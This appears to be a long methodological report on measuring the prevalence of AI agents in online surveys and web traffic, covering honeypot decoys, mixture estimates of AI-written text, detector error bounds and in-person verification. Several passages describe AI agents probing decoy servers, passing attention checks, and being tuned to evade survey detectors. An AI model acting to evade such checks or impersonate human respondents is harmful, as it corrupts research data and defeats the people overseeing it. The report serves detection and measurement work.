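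If the December 2025 total includes the eight original suspects, detections by the Palisade decoys fell from nearly three a month in the first three months to about 0.6 a month afterwards. This is poor evidence that agents became less common. Attempts of all kinds also fell, from about 2.7 million a month to about 0.8 million, perhaps because fewer decoys were online. Suspected agents made up roughly one attempt in a million in the first period and 0.7 in a million in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

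A count can also rise because the decoy has become better known. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment with a decoy that posed as a server offering tools to AI models. Uses of its tools rose from 39 in May 2026 to 877 by mid-July. More attackers may have been active by then, but the server had also had more time to appear in search engines and on attackers' lists of targets. A few busy visitors could also account for much of the rise, since only 24 of the roughly 1,000 sources that reached the decoy went on to exploit it. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that a single AI agent carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes on one of AWS's decoys, with almost no human help.

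AWS has also published a much larger increase. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that decoys imitating flaws in AI software received about 689,000 hits in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. These hits were attacks on AI software, which both scripted bots and agents can carry out, so the ninefold rise does not measure growth in the number of agents.

A decoy that never changes can catch more attackers per day, even if no new ones have appeared, if the existing attackers search faster. 林 reports that the median time before an attack of this kind reached a new AWS decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Eleven times as many attackers could explain the change, but so could the same number searching eleven times as fast.

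### Agents that have no reason to visit

Attackers choose their targets, so the visitors to a decoy are not a random sample of agents. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their decoys were ordinary servers open to the public, and that attackers interested in more secure systems might use more sophisticated methods. Suppose that 1,000 agents are active: 900 pursue particular organisations and 100 look for any weak server. If the decoys attract none of the first group and 10% of the second, and detect 80% of the agents they attract, they will detect eight agents. A researcher who knew the 10% and 80% rates would correctly estimate that the second group had 100 members, but would have no evidence that the other 900 agents existed. Neither adding more decoys of the same kind nor using capture-recapture between decoys would reveal them.

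Some agents also recognise decoys, and the test agents in *Honeyval* (2026), for example, had the option of reporting a suspected decoy and leaving.

Selection can also exaggerate the threat to ordinary servers. Reworr and Volkov gave their decoys tempting names and advertised them where hackers look for targets, so agents may have visited them more often than they visit a typical server.

Agents that take surveys have almost no chance of reaching such a decoy, because someone who runs software to collect survey payments has no reason to make it break into a server. The number of detections therefore can't be used to estimate how many agents are on Prolific or MTurk. The mix of models that attackers use may also differ from the mix used for surveys, since hacking and answering questionnaires require different abilities and models differ in which of these tasks they refuse.

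A decoy survey would be closer to the problem, but it would lose the main advantage of a honeypot. Operators send agents to surveys for the money, so few would send them to a decoy that did not pay. A decoy that paid would draw much the same mix of people and agents as any other survey, and researchers would again need checks to tell them apart.

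## Can patterns in a whole dataset measure the agents without identifying them?

Researchers can use a statistical method called mixture estimation to estimate the share of agents in a dataset without deciding which participants are agents, whereas checks and decoys try to recognise agents one at a time. If agents and people differ on average, the overall average of a dataset that contains both will fall between the two averages, and the larger the share of agents, the closer it will be to the agents' average.

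Suppose that a word appears in 1% of people's answers to a survey question and in 11% of AI-written answers, and that it appears in 2% of the answers to a new survey. Let h, m and x be these three rates, and α the share of the new answers that AI wrote. The Rogan-Gladen formula, with the word as a very weak check, then gives

α = (x − h) / (m − h) = (2 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 10%

In 1,000 answers, the word would appear in 11 of the 100 AI answers and 9 of the 900 human ones, so it would be almost useless for deciding whom to remove. With enough answers, though, its overall frequency can still be used to estimate the share that come from AI. The standard error of that estimate is 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 answers and 0.4 with 100,000.

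The estimate also depends on the two reference rates.

| Human answers with the word | AI answers with the word | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 10% |
| 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 5% |
| 2% | 11% | 0% |

In the last row, there is no AI text, but people have begun to use the word in 2% of their answers. The new survey looks the same in all four cases.

### Every adjective in a peer review

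In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) extended this idea from one word to all adjectives. They studied peer reviews for machine learning conferences, which are reports scientists write on each other's papers. Their human reference was reviews from 2018 to 2022 for one conference, ICLR. For the AI reference, they had a language model review papers under the same instructions.

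They then calculated how often each adjective appears in a sentence from each source. Multiplying these rates together, with one minus the rate for each adjective that is absent, gives the probability of a whole sentence if a person wrote it, P(x), and if AI wrote it, Q(x). The estimated AI share is the α that makes the whole collection most likely, which means the one that maximises the sum over all sentences of

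log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

This maximum-likelihood method gives the same 10% as the formula above when it uses a single word. Using many words makes it far more precise, but it wrongly assumes that the words in a sentence are independent.

The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true proportion for two conferences and within 2.4 for a third. The best method that classified each text separately was off by up to 6.2 points for ICLR and 11.2 for the other conferences. The researchers then applied their method to real reviews.

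| Conference | AI share before ChatGPT | AI share of 2023–24 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | No data | 16.9% |

Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no clear increase. The figures are shares of sentences, not of reviewers. Using ChatGPT to correct a review's spelling and grammar barely changed the estimate, but full reviews that ChatGPT expanded from a person's notes did count as AI text.

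These figures are now out of date. Pangram Labs, which makes a text detector, estimated that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) reports that more than half showed some AI involvement. The 21% estimate counts whole reviews, so it is not directly comparable with the 10.6% of sentences two years earlier.

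### Newer estimates

Liang's method needs samples of AI text, and its estimates depend on which samples are used. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two teams using different models and prompts estimated the AI share of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 18% and 35%. *Beyond Via* (2026) tries to solve this by giving each model and prompt its own word frequencies and its own unknown share, but models with similar vocabularies will be hard to tell apart.

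Holzwarth and her co-authors use no AI samples. They start with 379 words that became more common in 2024 and choose a set large enough that nearly every AI-edited paper should contain at least one of them. The AI rate, m, is then close to 100%, so they only need to estimate the human rate, which they do by extending the trend from 2018–2022. If some AI-edited papers contain none of the words, the result is a lower limit. In simulations, their estimates were within two percentage points of the truth.

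They applied the method to 1.2 million biomedical papers and found signs of AI writing or editing in 89% of those from December 2025. For abstracts alone, the figure was 68%. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, estimated that AI was used in at least 10% of 2024 abstracts. The new method gives 31% for that year.

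A set of words that appears in nearly every AI-edited paper will also appear in many human ones, so the estimate is sensitive to the human rate. Suppose a set appears in 97% of this year's papers and would appear in 90% of papers written without AI. If every AI-edited paper contains it, the AI share is 7/10, or 70%. If the human rate has risen to 94%, the share is 3/6, or 50%.

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied three methods to the same collection of Korean abstracts.

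| Method | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit from the best single word | 3.5% | 10.5% | 16.1% |
| Lower limit from a set of words | 7.8% | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Holzwarth's method | – | 41.9% | 72.1% |

The results are consistent, since the first two methods give only minimums. But a reader who saw just one of the 2026 figures could conclude that AI use was rare, common or nearly universal, depending on which one it was.

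None of these figures is a share of agents. Most of the AI text in scientific papers probably comes from authors who used a chatbot to draft or edit, and a survey answer that a person pasted from a chatbot may have the same vocabulary as one that an agent wrote. Separating pasted answers from agents' answers would take a third component in the mixture and evidence besides the text.

### Tests on text that must be human

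Researchers can test a mixture method on text from before ChatGPT, where the true share of AI text is close to zero. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied Liang's method to computer science papers from 2020–2022. It attributed 1.9% of ordinary papers to AI, but 13.1% of papers that review or comment on a field. They used the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct later estimates for this bias. For 2025, the corrected shares were 18.9% of ordinary papers and 28.2% of reviews, while Pangram's detector gave 23.3% and 43.3%. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, the same kind of method gave an average of 14.9% for human text and 88.8% for AI text, so a raw estimate of 15% from that version would not be evidence of AI use.

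Some groups of people write more like a language model than others. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) applied a single benchmark to papers from 2021 and got an average AI share of 4.4%. The share was below 1% in mathematics and physics but 17% in economics and management. With a separate benchmark for each combination of country and field, the average stayed about the same, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) similarly uses a separate model for each major category of job advertisement.

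Surveys need this precaution too. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used four language models to classify open answers as AI-generated or not, and compared four surveys from 2021 with three from 2023–24. The last column below corrects for false positives, assuming that each model catches all AI answers. The true share would be higher if a model missed some.

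| Model used as detector | Flagged in 2021 | Flagged in 2023–24 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 54% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 56% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 39% | 32% |

The correction brings the four models' estimates much closer together, but the agreement is partly luck. In the July 2023 survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 49% of answers, while GPT-4 flagged 32%, which was below its 2021 average. Answers in that survey averaged 14 words, compared with about 30 in the 2021 surveys, so the false-positive rates from those surveys may not apply. Wang and colleagues similarly found that their survey detector worked worse when its human reference answers came from a different survey.

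### How the baselines go stale

Text from before language models is plentiful and certainly human, but it is an imperfect baseline because people's language has changed since, partly because of AI. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined unscripted podcasts, where speakers cannot paste in a chatbot's words. It compared the use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT models used often, with a weighted combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more common than expected in science and technology podcasts. Its use later fell below the expected level, by 35% in a sample covering all topics.

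In the one-word example, if the human rate rose by 44%, from 1% to 1.44%, the AI share would be 5.9% instead of 10%. If the human rate fell by 35%, the share would be 13%. The podcast figures are for speech, and the change in writing could be larger or smaller.

Yakura's team also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the people later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. A survey participant who talks to chatbots every day could therefore write AI-sounding answers without AI help.

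Other people avoid words associated with AI. Geng and Trotta found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after researchers identified it as a sign of AI in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept becoming more common. Rilla and colleagues expect some survey participants to avoid AI-sounding phrases as well. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) suggests that some words AI models use often may already have been growing more common, so a baseline needs to include the earlier trend.

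The AI reference also goes out of date. Yakura's team found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models, and Lee found that the typical AI words in Korean changed with each generation of models. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) uses text rewritten by GPT-3.5 as its AI reference for research grants. If newer models use the words typical of GPT-3.5 less often, this approach will underestimate AI use.

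Visokay and colleagues estimate how much of the web is AI-written, allowing their detectors' error rates to change from 2022 onwards. This widens the interval around their estimate, but recent web pages are unlabelled, so there is little evidence for how large a change to allow. Lee looked for drift inside individual abstracts. Of the 2026 abstracts that contained a word that had become more common, 7.3% also contained a certain plain verb that had become rarer, compared with 12.7% of the other abstracts. If the language were changing one word at a time, the old and new words should appear together more often. The pattern suggests that a model rewrote whole abstracts, although authors who had adopted the entire style could also produce it.

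For a survey, the best solution is to collect a new baseline by asking the same questions, during the same weeks as the main survey, of people whose identity researchers have verified. This measures how people write now, though it is expensive and people may write differently when someone is watching.

### Timing, variety and other signals

The mixture formula works for any measurement on which people and agents differ. In one of the surveys that Wang and colleagues used, the standard deviation of a person's answer lengths was typically 0.67 times their average length, compared with 0.33 for AI imitations. If those ratios are means, a survey with a mean ratio of 0.60 would be about 21% agents. Every such measurement needs a human baseline, and each can shift for reasons unrelated to agents.

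| Signal | Human baseline needed | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual completion times | Times for the same questions on the same devices | Slow pages, or people who have seen the questions before |
| Activity at all hours | When people on that platform usually take part | Night workers or several time zones |
| Near-duplicate answers | How often people's answers to that question coincide | An obvious answer, or text copied from one website |
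| Reduced variety | The spread of answers among similar people | A major news event or narrower recruitment |
| Shared devices or networks | How often genuine participants share them | Families, universities and mobile networks |
| A jump after a product launch | The same study before the launch, and its usual fluctuations | New screening, pay or recruitment |

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to classify accounts on Moltbook, a forum opened to AI agents in January 2026. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, software that activates them on a schedule. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average. He treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by a person's prompts. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second.

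The method probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its ratio is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. An interruption can raise the ratio even more. Ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, perhaps because a laptop was off, give a ratio of about 1.5. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other reasons for irregular posting, including replies to mentions and retries after errors. In *Form Without Function* (2026), 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents were irregular, including one with a median of 0.012 seconds between actions, too fast for any person.

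Li's main validation used a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after it ended, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts had more attentive operators, but not that those operators wrote or prompted the posts.

Regular posting around the clock is therefore good evidence of automation, while irregular posting and daily rhythms are only weak evidence of a person. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) notes that people are largely absent overnight, but in *Let There Be Claws* (2026) the 20 most active Moltbook agents were all busier at some hours than others, and several were active for only a few hours a day.

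Near-duplicates can reveal answers copied from a chatbot. Zhang, Katoh and Pei had language models answer survey questions, then looked for participants' answers that closely resembled the models' answers. With a strict threshold for similarity, they found one match among 643 answers from 2021 and 40 among 1,884 from 2023–24, all 40 from MTurk. With a looser threshold, 11.0% of the 2021 answers matched, compared with 9.7% of those from 2023–24, because people often give similar answers too.

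Agents may also reduce the variety of opinion in a survey. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared simulated respondents with a real US election survey. In 40% of demographic subgroups, more than 95% of the real respondents gave the same answer on abortion. Among GPT-4's simulated respondents, this happened in 80% of subgroups. But a small share of agents would barely change the overall spread of answers, and a survey of like-minded people would also show little variety.

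A sudden change is more convincing if it fits the date of a launch and no other date. Yakura's team repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had launched in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable rise. Survey platforms could test the launch of a new browsing agent in the same way. Possible causes can still be close together in time. One team attributed the decline of "delve" to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began in April, soon after the publicity about AI words. If people adopt agents gradually, there might be no sudden change.

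### One operator or many customers

A cluster of similar accounts may belong to one operator or to many unrelated people who use the same product. Moltbook had large clusters of the first kind. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, posting within a second of one another, and that their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. He also cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each.

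Accounts belonging to unrelated customers of one AI product can look almost as similar as accounts run by one operator, because the product may determine their writing style, typing rhythm, internet addresses and device settings. OpenAI's Operator determined its users' addresses and device settings. Better signs of a common operator include a shared payment account, invented biographies built from one template, and accounts that repeatedly start and stop together. Even shared timing can mislead, because a fault at an AI company stops all its customers' agents at once.

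Researchers can measure the similarity that the product causes by having unrelated people use it to complete the same survey. Only similarity beyond that level points to one operator. The number of operators also affects the margin of error, as it does in capture-recapture. If 60 customers each sent one agent, a similar survey next week should attract about 60, but a single operator who sent all 60 might send another 60 or none.

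## How much of an estimate survives when agents adapt to the checks?

Researchers measure a check's sensitivity on agents they bought or built. The agents they want to count belong to operators who earn money only if the agents pass, so an operator who keeps losing accounts has a reason to change the software. The measured sensitivity may then no longer apply.

Sensitivity can fall even if no operator changes anything. Suppose a platform has 80 crude agents, which its check catches 90% of the time, and 20 careful agents, which it catches 10% of the time. The check catches 74 of the 100, and the platform bans them. Eight crude agents and 18 careful ones remain. The next time the check runs, it catches about nine of these 26, so its sensitivity has dropped from 74% to 35%. A researcher who still assumed 74% would estimate 12 agents.

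### The range when sensitivity is uncertain

Researchers can allow for this by assuming less. Suppose they know the false-positive rate f, but know only that the check catches at least a share s of the agents in the population. In the correction formula, a lower sensitivity means a higher prevalence. The lowest possible prevalence therefore comes from a sensitivity of 100%, and the highest comes from s:

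(p − f) / (1 − f) ≤ π ≤ (p − f) / (s − f)

The table shows this range for a flagged share of 3% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| The check catches at least | Lowest prevalence | Highest prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of agents | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| 3% | 1.0% | 100% |

In the last row, every participant could be an agent, since the check would flag 3% of them.

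The lower limit does not depend on s, so it holds however well the agents have adapted. But it becomes less informative as more agents learn to pass, because the flagged share falls towards f and the lower limit falls towards zero.

The upper limit on the AI share rises slowly at first as detectors miss more AI text, so moderate adaptation has little effect on the estimate. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial text detectors. The detectors missed at most 1% of passages that AI models had written from a short prompt, but 10% to 18% of passages in which the models imitated a particular author. Two of the detectors missed 10% and 11% of the imitations and flagged none of 495 human passages. If a detector like either of these two flagged 3% of a collection, the AI share would be between 3.0% and 3.4%.

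Those passages were about 500 words long. Survey answers are much shorter, and Wang and colleagues found far lower sensitivities on them when AI imitated particular respondents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best existing detectors caught 4.5% of the imitations, and the team's own method caught 15.5%. A flagged share of 3% could then mean a prevalence of up to 57% with the existing detectors, or up to 14% with the new method.

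In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) derived limits of this kind for the early coronavirus pandemic, assuming that tests caught between 70% and 95% of infections. He explains why the assumption should be about this share, known as the test's sensitivity. Other researchers had instead assumed that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative were infected, which meant that no data could bring the upper limit on prevalence below 40%. Similarly, a platform that assumed at most 1% of the participants who pass its check are agents would have assumed most of what it was trying to estimate.

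Both limits also depend on an accurate value of f. If f could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the lower limit in the example could be anywhere from zero to 2%. Uncertainty about f usually arises because some of the "known humans" in the validation sample may be agents. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that this uncertainty widens the range less than it might seem to, because the possible values of the two error rates depend on each other.

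Suppose that 1% of the presumed humans were really agents, and that the check flagged 2% of the whole presumed-human group. If the check catches 90% of agents, its true false-positive rate is 1.1% and the prevalence in the survey is 2.1%. If it catches only 10%, the false-positive rate is 1.9% and the prevalence is 13%. Combining the 1.1% false-positive rate with the 10% sensitivity would give a prevalence of 21%, but that false-positive rate is correct only if the check catches 90% of agents.

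### When agents behave almost like people

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* proves a limit on every possible check. A check flags some behaviours and passes the rest. For any set of behaviours, we can compare the probability that an agent's behaviour falls in the set with the probability that a person's does. The largest difference for any set is the total variation distance, d. It is zero if agents and people behave identically and 1 if their behaviour never overlaps. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the two probabilities for the set that the check flags, so

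s ≤ f + d

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that the share of AI text a detector catches can exceed the share of human text it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. The proof holds for any recorded behaviour. To catch 90% of agents while flagging 1% of people, a check needs a distance of at least 89 percentage points. If the distance is 5 points, a check that flags 2% of people can catch at most 7% of agents.

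Researchers can still estimate prevalence with such a check, but they need very large samples. In the next table, the true prevalence is 5% and the false-positive rate, f, is 2%. The second column gives the number of respondents needed to keep the margin of error from sampling within 2 percentage points. The third gives the number of known humans needed to keep the margin of error from measuring f within 2 points.

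| Sensitivity minus false-positive rate | Respondents | Known humans |
|---|---|---|
| 78 points | 880 | 280 |
| 20 points | 7,000 | 4,200 |
| 5 points | 84,000 | 68,000 |
| 1 point | 1.9 million | 1.7 million |

With a gap of 5 points, the check flags 2.25% of a population with 5% agents, compared with 2% of a population with none. A small shift in how often people fail the check would hide that difference, however large the sample.

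Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue more hopefully, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that many independent observations of the same account can reveal a lot even if each one reveals little. Suppose a check flags an agent in 7% of studies and a person in 2%. A platform that looked at 200 studies per account and classified accounts with at least ten flags as agents would catch about 90% of agents and misclassify fewer than 1% of people. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between agents' and people's results, so halving that distance requires about four times as many.

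Platforms have histories of this length, as the records donated to Sehgal's team showed. But *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* argues that real observations are seldom independent. A person with an unusual browser may fail the same check in every study, and an agent that passes it once may always pass. An operator may also use an agent for only some studies, or change accounts before the history is long enough.

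Nobody knows the distance for agents in real panels, but it is at least as large as the gap any check achieves. Wang's method achieved an average gap of about 23 points, so the distance there averaged at least that much. If a check fails, the distance may still be large, because the check may be a bad one.

### Pressures on the gap

Capable agents have become cheap to run. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small open models 200 times each on a single computer in about three hours. The models passed the attention checks on the survey's text and image pages in every run. The team built the survey itself, so the models faced no platform screening. Rilla and colleagues compared nine agents and concluded that deployment costs may not deter operators for much longer. They did not optimise any of the nine to evade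 their checks, so sensitivity could be lower against agents that were.

Detectors also have trouble with agents unlike those in their training data. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, three of four detectors trained only on people and scripted bots classified 30% to 39% of AI agents as human. After the researchers added agents to the training data, the detectors missed none, even when the researchers disguised the mouse movements in increasingly realistic ways. This is good evidence that some differences between agents and people remain detectable after a serious attempt to hide them. However, the real agent sessions all came from Claude using one kind of browser-control software, and that software produced the signs that identified the agents.

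Targeted changes can weaken a detector considerably. When Wang's team had its imitations hide some of the cues its own method uses, the average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.66. In one of the three surveys, it fell to 0.56, close to guessing.

Gordon doubts that operators could adapt so precisely. He argues that Westwood could adjust his agent's instructions to remove telltale signs, while an operator in the field could not. This is a fair point about a single unfamiliar survey, but an operator whose agents take thousands of surveys will meet the same kinds of check repeatedly and can see which accounts remain active.

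AI companies could make their products refuse to take surveys. Westwood thinks they have little interest in doing this because they want models that can handle such tasks, according to Academia Sinica's report on a talk he gave. He also expects every current detection method to fail eventually.

Other pressures reduce the number of agents without making them easier to detect. Gordon lists low pay, a limit of one account per person, and permanent bans with loss of earnings. Verasight's *A Simple, but Crucial, Strategy for Keeping Bots and AI Fraud out of Surveys* (2026) recommends limiting how many surveys each respondent can take. In *The “Existential Threat” of AI Agents to Survey Research* (2026), Litman says that most agents stalled partway through a survey unless his team gave them substantial help, and that manual fraud is still cheaper than fraud with sophisticated agents. He calls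 that barrier temporary. All three sources come from companies that sell access to participants, but their argument is plausible because an operator needs many paid surveys to recover the cost of building a good agent.

Low pay may instead encourage ordinary participants to use agents. The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* describes a store manager in Miami who starts a $2.50 survey himself, groans at an open-ended question and tells an agent to finish. He has no development costs to recover, and a boring or badly paid survey gives him more reason to delegate. The essay recommends making surveys easier to answer than to hand over, for example by accepting two or three words instead of a paragraph.

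Deterrence also complicates the estimate. In the example at the start of this section, flags fall by 88% after the ban, from 74 to nine, while the number of agents falls by only 74%. A platform that judged the ban by the drop in flags would overstate how well it worked.

### Secret or published checks

Companies keep their checks secret to slow adaptation. There is some evidence that signs of AI become less common once they are well known, as the word "delve" did in scientific abstracts.

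Secrecy also prevents outsiders from verifying results. Westwood and Gordon have each made this complaint about the other's work, and Gordon has invited Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks.

Companies that test their own tools also choose which agents to test them on, as Prolific did, and how to measure success. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared the company's own system with others, using 150 sessions for each, and scored them by the percentage of bots they identified. A system that flagged every visitor would get a perfect score.

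Publishing a check reduces its sensitivity as agents learn to pass it, but its false-positive rate should stay the same because honest participants have no reason to change how often they fail. Any researcher can measure that false-positive rate on their own participants, so the lower limit on prevalence remains sound. The upper limit depends on sensitivity and becomes less reliable. A published check is therefore better suited to showing that some agents are present than to showing that there are few, which is better done with a secret check.

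A company can keep its checks secret and still publish their error rates, which are all that the correction formula requires. It could also publish each check after retiring it, which would let outsiders re-examine old estimates without helping current operators much.

### Seeded agents

Independent auditors could measure a secret check's sensitivity by placing AI agents they run themselves among a survey's real participants. The platform would not know which accounts were the auditors', and the auditors would remove the agents' answers before anyone analysed the data. In a live panel, this would test the platform's screening as well as the final check.

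The closest existing plan is the Bot Olympics, in which judges at MIT will mix agents with real people. CloudResearch intends to hold it every three months, because developers could remove the signs that identify today's agents within months. The company wrote that the first round was under way and results were expected within weeks, but the slides that Paris presented in July 2026 contain none. They also give inconsistent sample sizes, with a total of 200 in one place and 500 people plus 500 runs per agent in another. The sample size matters because a detector that flagged none of 100 people could still have a false-positive rate of 3%.

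The auditors should not average their results over the seeded agents. Suppose a check catches 95% of runs by one agent, 70% by another and 25% by a third. With a flagged share of 3% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the average sensitivity of 63% implies a prevalence of 1.6%. But operators would prefer the agent that passes most often. The check's 25% sensitivity to that agent gives an upper limit of 4.3%, which holds only if no agent in the field passes more often.

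A prize should attract better agents than a company would build to test itself. Litman compares it to the magician James Randi's $1 million prize for proof of paranormal powers, which nobody won. An unclaimed prize would not be enough to show that bots can be detected, though Litman concludes in his slides that it would. An operator with an undetectable agent might not enter, because using the agent could earn more than $50,000 and entering would give the detectors' makers 500 examples of how it behaves.

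### Rotating checks

A platform could keep several unpublished checks and replace them before operators have time to adapt. It should also run at least one silent check, which never leads to a ban or a refused payment. Operators would get no feedback from a silent check. Agents that pass it would also be no more likely to avoid a ban than agents that fail it, unless it relies on the same signs as the checks that lead to bans.

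Comparing checks can reveal adaptation. Suppose a platform validated two checks a year ago, one silent and one that leads to bans. If the silent check now gives a prevalence estimate of 4% and the other gives 1%, the gap between the second check's sensitivity and its false-positive rate may have shrunk to a quarter of its original size. But people may instead be failing the silent check more often, so the platform would need to measure that check's false-positive rate again.

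Every replacement check needs its own validation, which is expensive. A detector can also become less accurate when only the task changes. Wang and colleagues' FP-Agent classifier recognised seven agents by their behaviour. When they tested it on a kind of task left out of its training, its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by as much as 0.369. They did not design it to identify agents that were absent from its training. Rotating checks also cannot help if agents come to match people in everything a web page can record.

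### Verifying a random subsample

Researchers can avoid that limit by observing something other than the web page. An agent cannot attend an in-person interview, however well it completes a survey. Researchers could therefore estimate prevalence directly by verifying a random subsample of the survey's own participants in person, whereas *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used verified people only to validate its tests.

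In this invented example, 10,000 participants complete an online survey. The researchers choose 400 at random and offer to pay them for a supervised session in the same week. Interviewers confirm each person's identity and ask how they completed the survey. If all 400 came and all had answered for themselves, the prevalence of agents would probably be below 3/400, or 0.75%, however well agents could imitate people online.

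Now suppose that 300 of the 400 participants come to an interview and 100 refuse. The interviewers find that three of the 300 had an agent complete the survey. The 100 who refused could all be people or all be agents, so between three and 103 of the 400 submissions came from agents.

| Refusals out of 400 | Agents found | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
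| 100 | 3 | 0.8% | 25.8% |

Sampling error widens these ranges slightly. Inviting 4,000 people instead of 400 would reduce that error, but if a quarter still refused, the range would remain about 25 points wide.

Ignoring the refusals gives 3/300, or 1%. That is right only if people who used agents are as willing to attend as everyone else, which is unlikely. For the similar problem of people who never took a coronavirus test, Stoye suggests a compromise in which researchers assume a limit on how much the odds of being tested differ between infected and uninfected people. In the example, the prevalence is 3.0% if the odds of attending are one tenth as high for people who used agents, and 13% if they are one hundredth as high.

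The refusal rate can be used to estimate how many participants are hiding an agent. If every operator hiding an agent refuses, refusal works as a check with 100% sensitivity and a false-positive rate equal to the share of ordinary people who refuse. Suppose 22% of people on a panel recruited by post refuse the same invitation. With that as the false-positive rate, the 25% refusal rate implies that 3.8% of the sample were hiding an agent. If 24% of ordinary people refuse, the estimate falls to 1.3%. Better pay for the session would reduce refusals among ordinary people, as would telling participants when they join the platform that it may ask them to attend. That warning might also drive agents away, so the result would apply only to panels with the same rule.

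The sessions also improve the online checks by providing a realistic validation sample. In the example, this sample is the 297 people found to have answered for themselves, at home and unobserved. If the survey's check had flagged six of them, its false-positive rate would be about 2%, with an interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.4%.

An identity check alone would not be enough, because the store manager in Miami could show a passport and prove that he owned his account. Video calls are weaker evidence than meetings in person, since Litman's slides mention fraudsters who pose as someone else in video surveys. The interviewers therefore have to judge who answered the questions, and they will sometimes be wrong. Researchers could measure how often by asking some volunteers to have an agent complete the survey, then attend a session themselves and claim the work as their own. If the interviewers caught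 half of these volunteers, the three agents they found among the 300 people who attended would imply a true count of about six.

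## What do such counts show about how widely agents are deployed?

Even an exact count of the agents in one survey would be weak evidence of how many operate elsewhere on the internet. People use agents to earn money from surveys and to save time when shopping, so agents may be common on one kind of site and rare on another. Screening also varies between platforms. In the ten-platform audit, the same browser check flagged more than ten times as many respondents on MTurk as on any other platform. If surveys made up 1% of online activity and 5% of their participants were agents, those agents would add only 0.05 percentage points to the internet-wide share, and the share in the other 99% of activity would still be unknown.

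An internet-wide share would also have to count everything in the same unit, and websites mainly record requests rather than participants. Sandi Besen of IBM Research estimates in IBM's *The web's top user?* that a research agent makes about 20 searches to answer one question, so agents' share of requests can be far larger than the share of people who use them.

### Crawlers and agents in web traffic

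Companies that protect or analyse websites see far more of the internet than any survey platform does. Most of the companies cited here sell bot detection or protection, so they benefit if customers believe automated traffic is large and growing.

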